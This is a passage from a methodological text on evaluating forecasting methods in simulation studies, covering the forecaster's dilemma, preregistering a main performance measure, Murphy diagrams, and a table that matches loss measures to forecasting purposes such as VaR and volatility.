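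Over all 10,000 outcomes, the best forecaster has an MSE of 0.67 and the extremist one has an MSE of 6.96. On outcomes above 1.64, roughly the largest 5%, the extremist forecaster does better, with an MSE of 1.61 compared with 2.12. Those outcomes are large partly because of large, unpredictable noise, so the best forecasts look too low and the exaggerated ones look good.

VaR forecasts have the same problem. Before the jump in A1, the true 95% VaR is 1.82. If the analyst counted only the dates with outcomes above 1.82, the forecast with the lowest expected check loss would be 2.40.

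A crisis episode is a milder case because it also contains quiet days. But analysts choose episodes such as 2008 because large losses occurred in them, which favours methods whose forecasts rise sharply. Li and colleagues observe that SAWS spikes more sharply than BAWS during extreme losses, and suspect that it overreacts to temporary shocks. SAWS's wins in the two crises may therefore partly reflect how the episodes were chosen.

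Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping dates by the forecast instead of the outcome, and *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives similar advice. To compare windows, an analyst could select the days when volatility over the previous month exceeded a fixed limit. This uses only information the forecasters already had. For forecasts of whole distributions, Lerch and colleagues also describe weighted scores that emphasise extreme outcomes without rewarding exaggeration.

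Simulations largely avoid this problem. The experimenter sets the regimes before drawing any outcomes, so averaging the loss within each regime doesn't favour exaggerated forecasts.

### One main measure or several

The main argument for fixing one measure in advance is that researchers who choose it afterwards can make almost any method win. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) show how easily this can be done in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*. They invented a prediction method that they did not expect to improve on existing ones, and preregistered a simulation to test it. As expected, it performed almost identically to the elastic net, the standard method it was based on, and no better than ordinary logistic regression.

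Pawel and colleagues then changed the data-generating process, removed the elastic net from the comparison and reported only some of the conditions, which made the invented method appear superior. They list choosing the performance measure after seeing the results as another such practice, and compare it to switching outcomes in a clinical trial. They add that a reasonable-sounding justification is usually easy to find.

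That is true of the results for the mean in A3. A supporter of SAWS could report MAB and argue that a forecast should be right on average, while a supporter of BAWS could report CR and argue that every error harms users. The argument for CR is better if the purpose is to forecast the mean, but it is much more convincing if the researcher makes it before running the simulation.

Using several measures helps because a single one rarely shows what went wrong. In A3, CR shows that SAWS performs badly for the mean, but not whether it reacts too slowly or too often. These faults need opposite changes to the threshold. Bias and variance together show that the problem is false alarms.

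Morris and colleagues reviewed simulation studies and found that, of those that mainly targeted an estimand, 92% reported bias, but only half reported the spread of the estimates and 35% reported the mean squared error. Readers of a study that reports only bias cannot tell whether an unbiased method is precise enough to be useful.

Even after choosing a target, a researcher has to choose among many consistent losses. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, see no obvious reason to prefer one of them over the others, and offer a way to check them all at once. For a 95% VaR forecast v and an outcome x, they pick a threshold θ and assign a penalty of

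0.05 if x ≤ θ < v,

0.95 if v ≤ θ < x,

and zero otherwise. One can think of a bank that buys protection whenever its VaR forecast is above θ. Buying protection that turns out to be unnecessary costs 0.05, and lacking it when the loss exceeds θ costs 0.95.

The check loss adds up the penalties over all thresholds equally, while other consistent losses weight some thresholds more than others. A method with a lower average penalty at every threshold is therefore better under every consistent loss for that quantile. Ehm and colleagues plot the average penalty against the threshold θ in what they call a Murphy diagram. If the curves of two methods cross, their ranking can depend on the loss.

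*Murphy Diagrams* (2017) extends the idea to joint forecasts of VaR and expected shortfall. Such a plot for the S&P 500 would help to show whether BAWS's lead depends on the joint loss that Li and colleagues chose. *Forecasting and Backtesting Gradient Allocations of Expected Shortfall* (2024) uses the same tool for forecasts of how much each branch of a company contributes to its total risk. But Murphy diagrams cannot settle a disagreement between MAB and CR, because MAB is not an average of consistent losses.

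A researcher can reasonably combine the two approaches by ranking the methods on one measure and using the others to explain the ranking. *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a binary index test* does this in a simulation study of diagnostic tests. Its main measure is bias, because its aim is to find a method that gives unbiased estimates. Mean squared error and the spread of the estimates help choose between equally biased methods. A researcher should report the supporting measures for every method and setting, including where they contradict the main one.

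### Matching the measure to the purpose

The most useful measure of whether a method adapts too slowly is its signed bias at each date after a break, divided by the size of the jump. For the mean, false alarms have little effect on this bias but can dominate the squared error. The method's variance on the same dates and the length of its chosen window show whether it adapts quickly by discarding too much data.

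MSE against the true mean is the natural choice for forecasts of a mean, and CR gives the same ranking. Squared bias and variance help explain the result. CL shows how large the improvement is compared with the noise that users will face anyway.

For setting risk limits, CR under check loss is a better measure than MSE, which penalizes limits that are too high and too low equally. It also helps to report the share of outcomes above the VaR forecast in each regime, which should be 5%. If SAWS keeps its old data in the second regime of A2, the share is well below 0.1%, and the bank holds about twice as much capital as it needs. When the mean then jumps to 2, roughly three quarters of outcomes initially exceed the outdated forecast.

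For volatility forecasts, QLIKE against the true variance is a good default, because squared error depends mostly on the volatile regimes and can reverse the ranking of the methods. Squared error is the better main measure for a user whose costs depend on the absolute error in the variance.

| Purpose | Main measure | Supporting measures |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing slow adaptation | Signed bias by date since the break, relative to the jump | Variance on the same dates, length of the chosen window |
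| Forecasting a mean | MSE against the true mean, or CR | Squared bias, variance, CL |
| Setting risk limits with VaR | CR under check loss | Share of outcomes above the forecast in each regime, signed error after each break |
| Setting risk limits with expected shortfall | Excess risk under a joint loss for VaR and expected shortfall | Murphy diagram, separate errors of the two forecasts |
| Forecasting volatility | QLIKE against the true variance | Squared error of the variance, both losses by regime |
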